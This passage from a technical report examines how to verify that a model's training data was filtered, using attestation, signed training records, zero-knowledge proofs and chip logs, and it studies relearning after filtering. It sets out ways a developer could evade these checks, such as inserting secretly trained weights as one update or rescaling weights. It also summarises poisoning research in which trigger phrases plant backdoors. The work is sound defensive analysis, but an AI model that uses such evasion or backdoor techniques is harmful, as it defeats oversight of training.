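Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that they can train on the same data more than once. Public random-number generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Anyone with the documents' hashes and r can recompute s and check the starting weights.

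The developer can then no longer present U, or a model trained on virology papers, as the starting point. They also cannot edit the dataset afterwards, because changing even one comma changes the seed, and the resulting starting weights and data order no longer match the recorded run. According to Choi and colleagues, this also rules out the forged logs of Kong and colleagues. The developer also cannot easily write documents that push the weights towards a chosen target. They would have to know the weights at the moment the program reads each document, but those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the document.

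Choi and colleagues argue informally that, for ordinary neural networks, it would be hopeless for the developer to instead try seeds until one leads to W\*. Reordering the units inside a layer doesn't change what the model computes, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent versions, more than 10²⁵⁰⁰. Training from a random start is as likely to end near one version as another, and most versions are probably far from W\*. The argument fails for linear models, which end up with nearly the same weights wherever they start.

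The scheme requires the developer to have the whole dataset, or at least each large instalment of it, before training on it. It therefore doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which generates its data during the run. The verifier must also have access to the data, code and checkpoints, or be able to run the checks on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

Other systems collect evidence during the training run. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor trains a copy alongside the developer and compares the two at the same steps. Liu and Sharma's system records every update as it happens. *ReplayAudit* (2026) registers the training specification before the run, records the run, seals the record, and only then picks which updates to repeat. The tested version doesn't yet prove that the recorded batches belong to the committed dataset, which a filtering claim would need.

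### Why "filtered" is harder to prove than "trained on X"

A developer can prove that a document was in the training data by showing that one update used it, but proving that no hazardous document was included requires accounting for every update, because any unrecorded one could have used such a document.

The difference shows up clearly in a test that Choi and colleagues developed. Language models briefly memorize what they have just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the test computes

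memorization = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the average score for each block of training data peaked at the checkpoint saved straight after that block. Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. By sampling 1% of the declared documents, a verifier can confirm that the developer used a block, and can notice if they secretly skipped even 5% of it.

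The verifier can test only documents they know about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one block of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% of computer code, and the memorization test showed no difference. Five per cent of a block was about 25 million tokens, enough for some 3,000 scientific papers of 8,000 tokens each.

Retraining the block did reveal the additions, but retraining takes so much computation that the verifier has to choose which blocks to repeat. Suppose a run has 1,000 blocks and the verifier repeats ten at random. The chance of missing the additions is about 0.1% if the developer added papers to half the blocks, but 99% if they added papers to only one. A large addition makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier can use that movement to choose which blocks to repeat. The developer can mask this by leaving out an equal amount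 of declared data, although the memorization test may then detect the omission. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few blocks.

More recent experiments confirm the weakness. Liu and Sharma found that memorization checks did not reliably detect added data. *OVIG* tested several methods against an attacker who knew the rules and adjusted the updates to steer particular answers. The memorization test and the original Proof-of-Learning check each failed in at least one setting.

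A cryptographic proof can show which data produced the weights only if it covers the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method proves only that the committed weights reach a certain loss on texts the auditor chose. The filtered model F and the unfiltered model U could both have a valid proof of that kind.

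## Binding the final checkpoint to the run that produced it

Finished weights do not show which data produced them, so the developer has to collect evidence during training and end the record with a hash of the final weights. Anyone holding the deployed weights can then hash them and compare. The unfiltered model U would fail this comparison, because its hash does not appear in an honest record of the filtered model F. The difficulty is stopping the developer from writing U's hash into F's record, or from adding unfiltered data at a step that nobody checks.

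Four designs show the range of approaches. One trains the model inside a TEE, another uses a software recorder that signs every update, a third combines zero-knowledge proofs with devices that monitor the network, and the fourth relies on logs that the chips keep.

### Training inside a trusted execution environment

The most direct approach is to run all of training inside a TEE and have the hardware sign hashes of the inputs and outputs. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) did this for small models with Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program on an ordinary processor. The program reads the dataset, architecture and training settings, trains the model and hashes the result. The processor then binds the weights to the data by signing a statement that contains hashes of the data, the trained model and the program itself.

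The signature covers only what the program hashed, so the verifier needs to know that the program read nothing else. Laminator replaces Python's usual command for opening a file with a version that hashes the file while reading it into memory, so nobody can change the file between hashing and use. It also runs under Gramine, software that by default gives a program in SGX access only to the files on a list. The program's measurement includes the hashes of files listed as "trusted", but the program can open files listed as "allowed" without any integrity check. The developer can't change the list unnoticed, but somebody has to read both the list and the code to be sure that the program couldn't read a second folder of documents.

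Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the job's running time. But the largest model had only 14.7 million parameters, and it took almost 11 hours to train because SGX doesn't cover graphics processors (GPUs).

Several of the same researchers later extended the idea to GPUs. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, together with an Nvidia H100 GPU that has a TEE mode of its own. What their system hashes depends on the operation:

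| Operation | What the system hashes |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The dataset before and after |
| Training | Training data, settings, architecture, tokenizer and trained weights |
| Fine-tuning, quantization or pruning | The weights before and after, settings, tokenizer, type of operation, and any adapter or dataset used |
| Answering one question | Weights, tokenizer, question and answer |
| Answering within a conversation | The same, plus the conversation so far |

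Whenever an operation uses the GPU, the statement also includes a signed token that describes the GPU's configuration.

A filter could run as a preprocessing step. Its statement would end with the hash of the filtered corpus, and the training statement would have to contain the same hash. The third row has the same form as the single-stage claim, Wᵢ = Tᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ), and for quantization it provides the evidence needed to establish transformation identity. The dataset is optional in that row, so a verifier should require it whenever the quantization method uses calibration data.

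The training row has no hash of the starting weights. The training program would normally create these weights itself, and the verifier has to check the code to confirm that the program draws them at random. If the code can load starting weights from a file, a developer could pass off already trained weights as the starting point.

### From the hashes to a signed report

The hashes reach the verifier in six steps:

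1. When the virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX software hashes its image, which includes the code that trains and measures the model.
2. Whoever wants the attestation sends a request that names the operation and includes a challenge, for example a fresh random number.
3. The virtual machine carries out the operation and hashes the inputs and outputs.
4. It places the name of the operation, the challenge and the hashes in a field called REPORTDATA.
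5. The processor combines this field with the hashes of the machine image and the TDX software, and computes an authentication code over everything with a key that no software can read. The result is the TDREPORT.
6. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the authentication code and signs the contents. The verifier receives this signed version, the QUOTE.

Between the last two steps, the report passes through software that the developer controls, but any alteration would invalidate the authentication code. The verifier checks the signature, then the challenge (so that the developer can't reuse an old report), then the machine image and the GPU token against reference values, and finally the hashes of the data and weights.

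Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled this protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches for logical flaws in security protocols. Their analysis confirmed that someone who controls the host machine can't forge a report, but it didn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

### Hashing data that training reads in random order

The training corpus of a large model doesn't fit in protected memory, so it usually stays on a disk that the developer controls, and the program fetches records as needed. Hashing the disk beforehand proves little, because the developer could still swap a record before the program fetches it. The system therefore hashes each record as it arrives.

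Training usually draws records in random order. An ordinary running hash gives a different result for every order, so nobody could compare it with a value published in advance. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead use a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime, so the order of the records doesn't affect the result.

If the prime is 11 and three records hash to 3, 5 and 7, the product of the hashes is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the developer replaces the last record with one that hashes to 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 10. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it infeasible to find other records that give the same remainder. If training uses a record twice, its hash enters the product twice, so the verifier also needs to know how many passes the run made over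 the data.

The system hashes each record together with its position in the dataset. Without the position, the developer's disk could return record 90 when the program requested record 12, and return record 12 later. The final product would still be correct, but the developer would have chosen the order of the training records, which can affect what a model learns.

If a filtering attestation gives an ordinary hash of the corpus, the verifier can't compare it directly with a multiset hash. The system can then issue a statement that both hashes belong to the same dataset.

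### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead at under 11% of running time for common operations. Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had an overhead of 5.6% when the data stayed on disk and 0.01% when it fitted in memory. Fine-tuning three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters had an overhead of at most 2.3%. The overhead slightly exceeded 11% in two of their results, at 11.2% for one benchmark test and 11.4% for a conversation of 50 questions.

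Measurement slows preprocessing by a much larger proportion. With the data on disk, preprocessing took 379 seconds with measurement and 236 without. The multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record whatever the operation, and preprocessing itself takes only about 4 milliseconds per record, compared with 43 for training GPT-2. Measurement would probably slow simple filters in the same way, but the delay occurs only once per corpus.

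All these figures compare two runs inside the protected mode, so they exclude the overhead of the mode itself. A more serious limitation is that the prototype had a single GPU, whereas Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16,384. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data, since multiset hashes of the shares combine into one for the whole corpus. They leave the rest of distributed training to future work, including what happens when one of the machines is corrupt. Their attestation for fine-tuning covers models of a useful size, but they have so far tried the attestation for pretraining only on a very small one.

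### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma avoid the need for special hardware. In their system, Training Witnesses, a recorder runs beside the training program and writes a "tape". The first entry fixes the starting weights, the initial state of the optimizer (the part of the program that turns gradients into updates) and the training function. Each update then adds an entry:

1. The recorder commits to the weights and optimizer state before the update, and to the batch of data.
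2. The program performs the update, and the recorder commits to the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The recorder derives a random number from everything committed so far. In the tests, this number called for a check on 1% of updates.
4. If it calls for a check, the recorder restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared training function and compares the results.
5. The recorder signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous one, with a key that it uses only once.

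The random draw comes after the commitments, so a developer can't cheat only on the updates that will escape a check. The chain of hashes prevents anyone from removing or reordering entries later. The recorder also measures the size of the compiled training function, because a large enough function could contain training documents in its code.

Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the recorder multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Suppose a row has two weights and its sketch is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch. To hide a change, the developer must alter both in a fixed proportion, for example by adding 0.04 to w₁ and subtracting 0.03 from w₂. In general, if the narrow matrix has l columns, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in a row, which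 makes the change easier to find by comparing individual weights.

Whenever the developer saves a checkpoint for release, the recorder writes a few weight values from random positions and a cryptographic hash of all the weights to the tape, in addition to the sketch. A verifier who holds the final weights recomputes the sketch and the full hash and looks for both on the tape.

Liu and Sharma separately prove that if every update on the tape is valid but the final checkpoint isn't on it, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability, because the developer would need two sets of weights with the same hash. This bound doesn't depend on how many updates the recorder replays. A developer who presents U as the end of F's honest tape will therefore almost certainly fail, and would have to falsify the tape itself.

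The verifier receives the starting weights, but the proof doesn't establish what they contain, so they need a separate check here too. For pretraining, the verifier can ask for the random seed and regenerate the weights from it.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In runs on two GPUs, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This demonstration is much larger than the one with GPT-2 in a TEE, but the models are still far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

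The drawback is weaker security, since the recorder runs on the developer's own machine. The mathematical proofs assume a cryptographically secure way of attesting that the recorder ran correctly. The working version uses an obfuscated program instead, and Liu and Sharma assume that nobody can imitate it, extract its code or modify it without breaking the tape. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to forge a tape, and it failed after eight hours. They don't present this as a full security audit, and it is weak evidence that the recorder would withstand a developer with a security team and several months. Running the recorder inside a TEE would probably be safer, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

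### The odds of catching a bad update

If the recorder replays each update with probability p, and replaying a bad update always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one of k bad updates is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a developer wants to train on 305 million undeclared tokens, the amount in an experiment that the next section describes. With batches of 4 million tokens, these tokens fill about 76 updates. The table shows this case and two alternatives, all with p = 1%.

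| How the undeclared tokens enter | Bad updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| As whole batches | 76 | 53% |
| As a tenth of each batch | 763 | 99.95% |
| Through separate training, inserted as one update | 1 | 1% |

Spreading the data thinly makes the developer more likely to get caught, because replaying any affected update could expose it. Replaying 3.9% of updates instead of 1% would raise the chance of catching the developer from 53% to 95%.

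The last row is more worrying because the formula counts bad updates, not undeclared tokens. A developer could train a copy of the model on virology papers elsewhere, then record the resulting weights as though one ordinary update had produced them. Every later update would be genuine, and the final checkpoint would be on the tape. Liu and Sharma's theorem limits how many invalid updates can pass unnoticed, but not how much any one can change the weights. Their data experiments don't settle the question because they distributed the undeclared data uniformly. A verifier could look for a sudden jump, which might show up in the model's top predictions on each batch, which the tape can optionally store.

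The paper's own bound is also weaker than the simple formula in one respect. A replay compares the complete optimizer state, and training on undeclared documents would normally change that state. In this case the bound agrees with the formula, and each bad update has at least a 1% chance of detection. But a developer could record the correct optimizer state and alter only the weights, in a way that leaves the sketch unchanged. The guarantee then rests on comparing one randomly chosen weight, and the chance of catching a bad update is only guaranteed to be at least

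p × G / N

where N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number that the hidden change must touch. If the sketch kept one column in a hundred and the change affected every row, G / N would be about 1%. The guaranteed chance would fall to 1 in 10,000 per update, or 0.8% over 76 updates. For a change confined to a single row it would be close to zero, and the general theorem has to allow for that case.

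Such an attack may be difficult to carry out. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's answers on chosen texts while keeping its sketch fixed, and the sketch detected every altered version they report. 53% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a developer who only adds documents. If the developer designs the updates around the sketch, the evidence from this small model is encouraging but provides little guarantee.

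These odds all assume a single attempt. A developer who could quietly abandon a run whenever a replay exposed it would eventually succeed. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register each attempt and treat an aborted run as a rejection. Large training runs also stop for innocent reasons, such as hardware faults, so the verifier would need a rule for resuming them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of selected steps

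A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a recorder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that current systems can prove individual training updates and fold the proofs into one certificate for a run. These systems start with fine-tuning methods that train a small adapter, because the large base model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes close to proving the full claim for this kind of fine-tuning. Its proof makes public hashes of the weights before and after training, a hash of the data policy and a commitment to the dataset. A developer who swaps in a sample that the policy forbids, or who skips an update, can't produce a valid proof.

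Proving the whole of pretraining this way would be far too slow. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the developer prove only the steps that the verifier selects. The proofs would also follow the rounding that GPUs perform. Earlier systems converted the model to exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation.

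Before training, the developer publishes one commitment to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights:

H(H(specification) ∥ root(dataset) ∥ root(W₀))

Here ∥ joins strings, root means the root of a Merkle tree, and the specification describes the architecture and one complete training step. The verifier then picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it performed a full update on those documents, starting from W₀. This "genesis proof" shows that the specification describes a program that runs.

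During training, the GPUs hash intermediate results and publish the roots. The verifier can pick any step and any set of entries, and the developer has to repeat the computation and prove that it matches. If the verifier picks 4,605 entries at random, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of all entries is about 10⁻²⁰. Each step proof also shows that the root of the new weights follows from the root of the old weights and the gradients. Together, the step proofs link root(W₀) to root(W_T), the root of the final checkpoint. Anyone holding the deployed weights can recompute root(W_T).

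All the evidence so far comes from the developer, who could in principle invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The design therefore adds network taps, devices that the verifier attaches to the cables between machines. The taps hash the traffic, and the proof for a challenged step has to agree with the hashed traffic. They also count the exchanges between machines, which exposes a developer who performs more updates than declared. They can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

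For undeclared data, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if a developer trains on α times as much data as they committed to, Q random checks of the inputs detect it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks give 99% confidence if the developer doubled the data. But 305 million extra tokens in a run of a trillion make α only 1.000305, so the same confidence takes about 15,000 checks. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest about 10,600 challenges, only ten of which cover a complete step. At least 89% of steps would receive no check, so a single step that swaps in other weights would probably also go undetected.

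The developer can also commit in advance to claims about the data, including the hash of a filter. To check such a claim, the proof would include running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed documents. Suppose the classifier flags none of 23,000. The verifier can then be 99% confident that it would flag less than about 0.02% of the corpus, but in a corpus of a billion documents, that could still be up to about 200,000 documents. Running the filter over the whole corpus, for example in a TEE, gives a stronger result.

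Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. The largest part comes from making GPUs give bit-identical results on every run. They measured this part at 1.6 to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, and estimated most of the rest. Nobody has built the whole system or produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider such a proof the riskiest of thirteen open problems, and would count success on a million-parameter model as a milestone.

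A working prototype could take about three years, according to the blueprint. It would cover only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token, and nearly all go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The blueprint leaves support for such models and for reinforcement learning to later work.

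### Logs that the chips keep

An attestation, tape or proof of F's training doesn't reveal that the developer also trained U. To address this problem, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes making every large training run leave traces on the chips that perform it.

At random moments, a chip's firmware would pause the work, hash the portion of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and store the hash where the developer can't change it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For every hash they found, the developer would have to supply a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints) that leads to weights with that hash. The timing would be random because a developer who knew the moment in advance could load weights that would pass inspection just before it.

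Training U would therefore leave hashes that the developer could explain only by admitting to the unfiltered data or by forging a transcript. Shavit suggests that the chips also log a commitment to the data and settings at the start of a run, before the developer knows which weights the snapshots will capture. This makes forgery harder, but Shavit left open how to check transcripts in a provably secure way, and Choi and colleagues took up that problem later that year.

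A snapshot is linked to the final checkpoint only indirectly, because it will rarely coincide with the end of training. The verifier has to follow the transcript from the snapshot to the last checkpoint and compare that checkpoint with the deployed weights. Shavit notes that chips could also take snapshots while a model answers users, which would give more direct evidence of which model the developer serves.

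The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run. Training with 10²⁵ operations, spread over a year, would occupy about 314 H100 chips at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, each inspection has a 0.31% chance of selecting one of those 314. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the selected chip has a 95% chance of holding a relevant snapshot from the past 30 days. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, which used about a thirtieth of the computation, they would need to examine about 24,000.

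Shavit intended the scheme for large training runs and excluded small-scale fine-tuning, because a small run can finish before any chip logs a snapshot of it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the 305 million undeclared tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. One H100 at full speed could finish in three and a half hours, with about a 1.5% chance of logging even one snapshot. Inspecting every chip the developer owns would not raise that chance.

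## Mid-training and fine-tuning after the attested run

A record of pretraining ends with the hash of the last pretrained checkpoint, but developers rarely deploy that checkpoint without first training it further on data that the record doesn't cover. The deployed weights then have a different hash, so the verifier can tell that the weights changed after pretraining, but not what data the developer used. This matters because fairly small amounts of later training can undo the effect of filtering.

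### What the later stages add

Mid-training, also called annealing, continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, usually with more mathematics, code, instructions and science than ordinary web text. The developer raises the learning rate again and then lets it fall to near zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens, of which 10.7% was synthetic mathematics and 5% came from 1.2 million science PDFs. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used 50 billion tokens, 22.9% of them from academic papers. That share is higher than usual because they wanted an unfiltered model that knew enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference.

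A biology filter is most likely to flag scientific papers. The most permissive filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents (about 3.9 million of 410 million) and 2.02% of the annealing documents (about 1.8 million of 89 million). Annealing accounted for only 9% of the training tokens but nearly a third of the flagged documents, so an attestation limited to pretraining would not cover that third.

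Data seen late in training may also have a stronger effect on the model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, trained a 160-million-parameter model for a fixed amount on a target task, at different points in a stream of other text. The later the target data came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task afterwards. The tasks were harmless (sorting news stories and writing short descriptions), so the result is only suggestive for virology.

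Developers also borrow each other's mid-training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made by averaging the weights of three variants, each trained on a version of Olmo 3's mid-training mix. The first variant used the original mix. The second replaced one subset of science-heavy web pages with a fuller version, and the third added more data on mathematics and reasoning. An attestation that the original mix passed a filter would cover only the first variant, but the averaged model would need attestations covering all three.

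Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer trains the model on examples of requests and good answers, usually with far fewer tokens than in mid-training. This complicates the filter policy, because teaching a model to decline questions about pathogens normally means showing it such questions. Rathi and Radford did the equivalent with their medical stand-in, training filtered models on medical questions paired with one-sentence refusals. A keyword rule written for web pages would probably reject many such examples. The policy therefore needs a separate rule for fine-tuning data, perhaps one that allows hazardous questions but not hazardous answers, and the developer should publish it before fine-tuning begins.

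### Filtering both stages

Deep Ignorance is the most thorough public test of a filter across two stages. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by the 50 billion annealing tokens. Their filter had up to two steps. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. In the second, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared those it classified as harmless.

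The "strong" filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The "weak" filter was the same in pretraining but added the classifier in annealing, where it removed only 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so the model still saw a similar amount of science.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about facts related to biological threats but not dangerous themselves. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

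| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Options unseen | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist (strong) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist (weak) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

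All four filtered models scored close to chance when tested without the answer options, and none lost much general knowledge. Their results are so similar that the choice between the two filters seems to matter little at either stage.

However, every filtered model in the table was trained on filtered data in both pretraining and annealing. O'Brien and colleagues did not pretrain a model on filtered data and then anneal it on unfiltered data, which is the case that should concern a verifier whose attestation covers only pretraining. They did publish checkpoints from the end of pretraining, so another group could run that experiment.

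In one failed experiment, the researchers rewrote the hazardous papers to contain false information and mixed them into annealing, hoping to make the knowledge harder to recover. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that biology-related text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a higher score after a late training stage doesn't prove that the model learned hazardous facts, though it suggests the stage contained related text.

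### Relearning what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. They made two passes over the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 updates. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after training. A different attack, which alters the model's internal activations instead of its weights, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but not on the other test.

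The paper presents 305 million tokens as the amount its models withstood. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite the same figure as the most needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that the computing costs under $100. A verifier should probably plan on 305 million tokens being enough to recover it.

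O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that the real obstacle may be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build. That may slow down an outsider, but not the developer, whose own filter has already separated out the hazardous documents.

Other work from 2026 gives very different amounts:

| Work | Model | Later data | Share of pretraining tokens | What recovered |
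|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% | Answers to biology questions |
| Roland and colleagues | Language, 800 million | About 40 million tokens | 0.25% | Prediction of specialist text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | Prediction of medical papers |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Under 1.4 billion tokens | Under 0.45% | Prediction of viral proteins |

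Roland and colleagues come closest to testing what a developer would do. They pretrained a model on 16 billion tokens that excluded four specialist domains, including virology, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each domain, mixed with ordinary data. Each copy performed about as well in its domain as a model that had seen that domain throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning on dual-use material can therefore largely undo the effect of filtering it out, at least for this small model.

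The lowest figure comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, perhaps a dozen articles, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This probably overstates how fast it learned medicine. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so a few papers may have given the filtered one an advantage in style and vocabulary that has little to do with medical facts. The test also measured text prediction, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers, which are harder to restore.

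Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to increase the number of tokens a filtered model needs to catch up. During pretraining, they regularly interrupted normal training with updates meant to make the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Like the modular models described earlier, such a model strictly fails the filtering claim. To allow the method, a verifier would have to write an exception into the policy and check the training code to confirm that those updates made the model worse at predicting the documents, not better.

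It isn't clear whether larger models are harder to retrain. For plain filtering, Glarou and Jaggi needed roughly the same number of tokens at every size, a smaller share of pretraining for larger models, which train on more data. That fits Rathi and Radford's results. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more tokens, and Roland and colleagues found that half a million tokens restored less in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters. None of these experiments used a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

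Rosati and colleagues dispute that slow relearning has much to do with filtering. They multiplied one set of attention weights in the Deep Ignorance models by 8 and divided a matching set by 8. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but gradient descent moves its weights differently. After 293 updates on WMDP-Bio questions, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling.

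They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to slow relearning once one accounts for the rescaling. That seems too strong. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model reached 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, although the difference is uncertain with three runs each. The attack was also short and used only plain gradient descent.

With the opposite rescaling, the unfiltered model took 225 updates to reach 60% on its training questions, compared with 150 for the ordinary filtered model. A developer could therefore make the unfiltered model U relearn as slowly as a filtered one without removing any documents from its training data. This makes slow relearning poor evidence that a model's training data was filtered.

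### How much a verifier can afford to miss

Each of the roughly 131,000 updates in a Deep Ignorance run used about 4.2 million tokens. At that size, the 40 million tokens in Roland and colleagues' experiment would fill about ten updates, and the 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's would fill about a fortieth of one.

The verifier needs a record of every stage that changes the weights, however short, because the evidence doesn't support any safe minimum size. For example, a rule that exempted any stage with less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining from attestation would exempt every case in the table of relearning results.

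The same applies to gaps within a stage. Roland and colleagues also tested a filter that had labels for only half the data and let the rest through, which left roughly 20 million tokens of each specialist domain in a corpus of 16 billion. Although the filter had removed half of the material in those domains, the resulting model still predicted them as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the compute.

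The content of a later training stage matters more than its length. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Honest developers can therefore give a filtered model a great deal of unrelated training without restoring the hazardous knowledge, but the verifier still needs evidence that the training was unrelated.

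"Unrelated" can also be hard to define. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which their filter allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so a gap remained. But a developer could follow the filter policy fully and still recover part of the capability the filter was meant to prevent. That would be a weakness in the policy, since the link between weights and data would still be sound.

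### Implanting a behaviour

Other research has found that even fewer documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that contained a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had a short piece of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of them, about 420,000 tokens, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

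The number of poisoned examples needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model of 4 billion parameters to make hidden calls to software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In both works, the count matters much more than the share, so adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack. Further training on clean data did weaken the planted behaviour somewhat in Souly and colleagues' tests.

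These results are weak evidence of how much data it takes to restore filtered knowledge. A planted behaviour is one simple rule that every poisoned document repeats, whereas virology is a large number of separate facts, which a model can't learn from 250 documents that all teach the same rule. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Doing that to the filtered model F would make it comply with requests for help with a virus, but wouldn't give it the virology knowledge it lacks.

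The two problems also need different evidence. The poisoned documents contain no hazardous biology, so they would pass a biology filter. A developer could therefore prove all three clauses of the filtering claim for a model that contains a backdoor. A complete record would still help once the backdoor was discovered, because investigators could search the committed data for the documents that caused it.

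### Customers and downloaders

Sometimes a customer, rather than the developer, chooses the later training data. Many providers let customers upload examples and fine-tune a private copy of the model, or train an adapter for it. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their poisoning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo this way, through OpenAI's public interface. A customer who had papers containing hazardous knowledge could try to train a model on them by the same route.

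The provider can attest this kind of stage, because it runs the training and holds the weights. It could use the attestation format for fine-tuning described in the previous section, with the customer's upload as the dataset. It could also run the filter on each upload inside a TEE, so that a verifier can learn, without reading the data, whether it passed. The customer can't attest the stage alone, because they don't have access to the weights.

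A provider with thousands of customers who each fine-tune its model has thousands of models, each with its own last stage of training. "Our models are filtered" could mean all of them or only the standard one. The provider should say which, and a verifier should check that the servers answering the general public don't load a customer's version.

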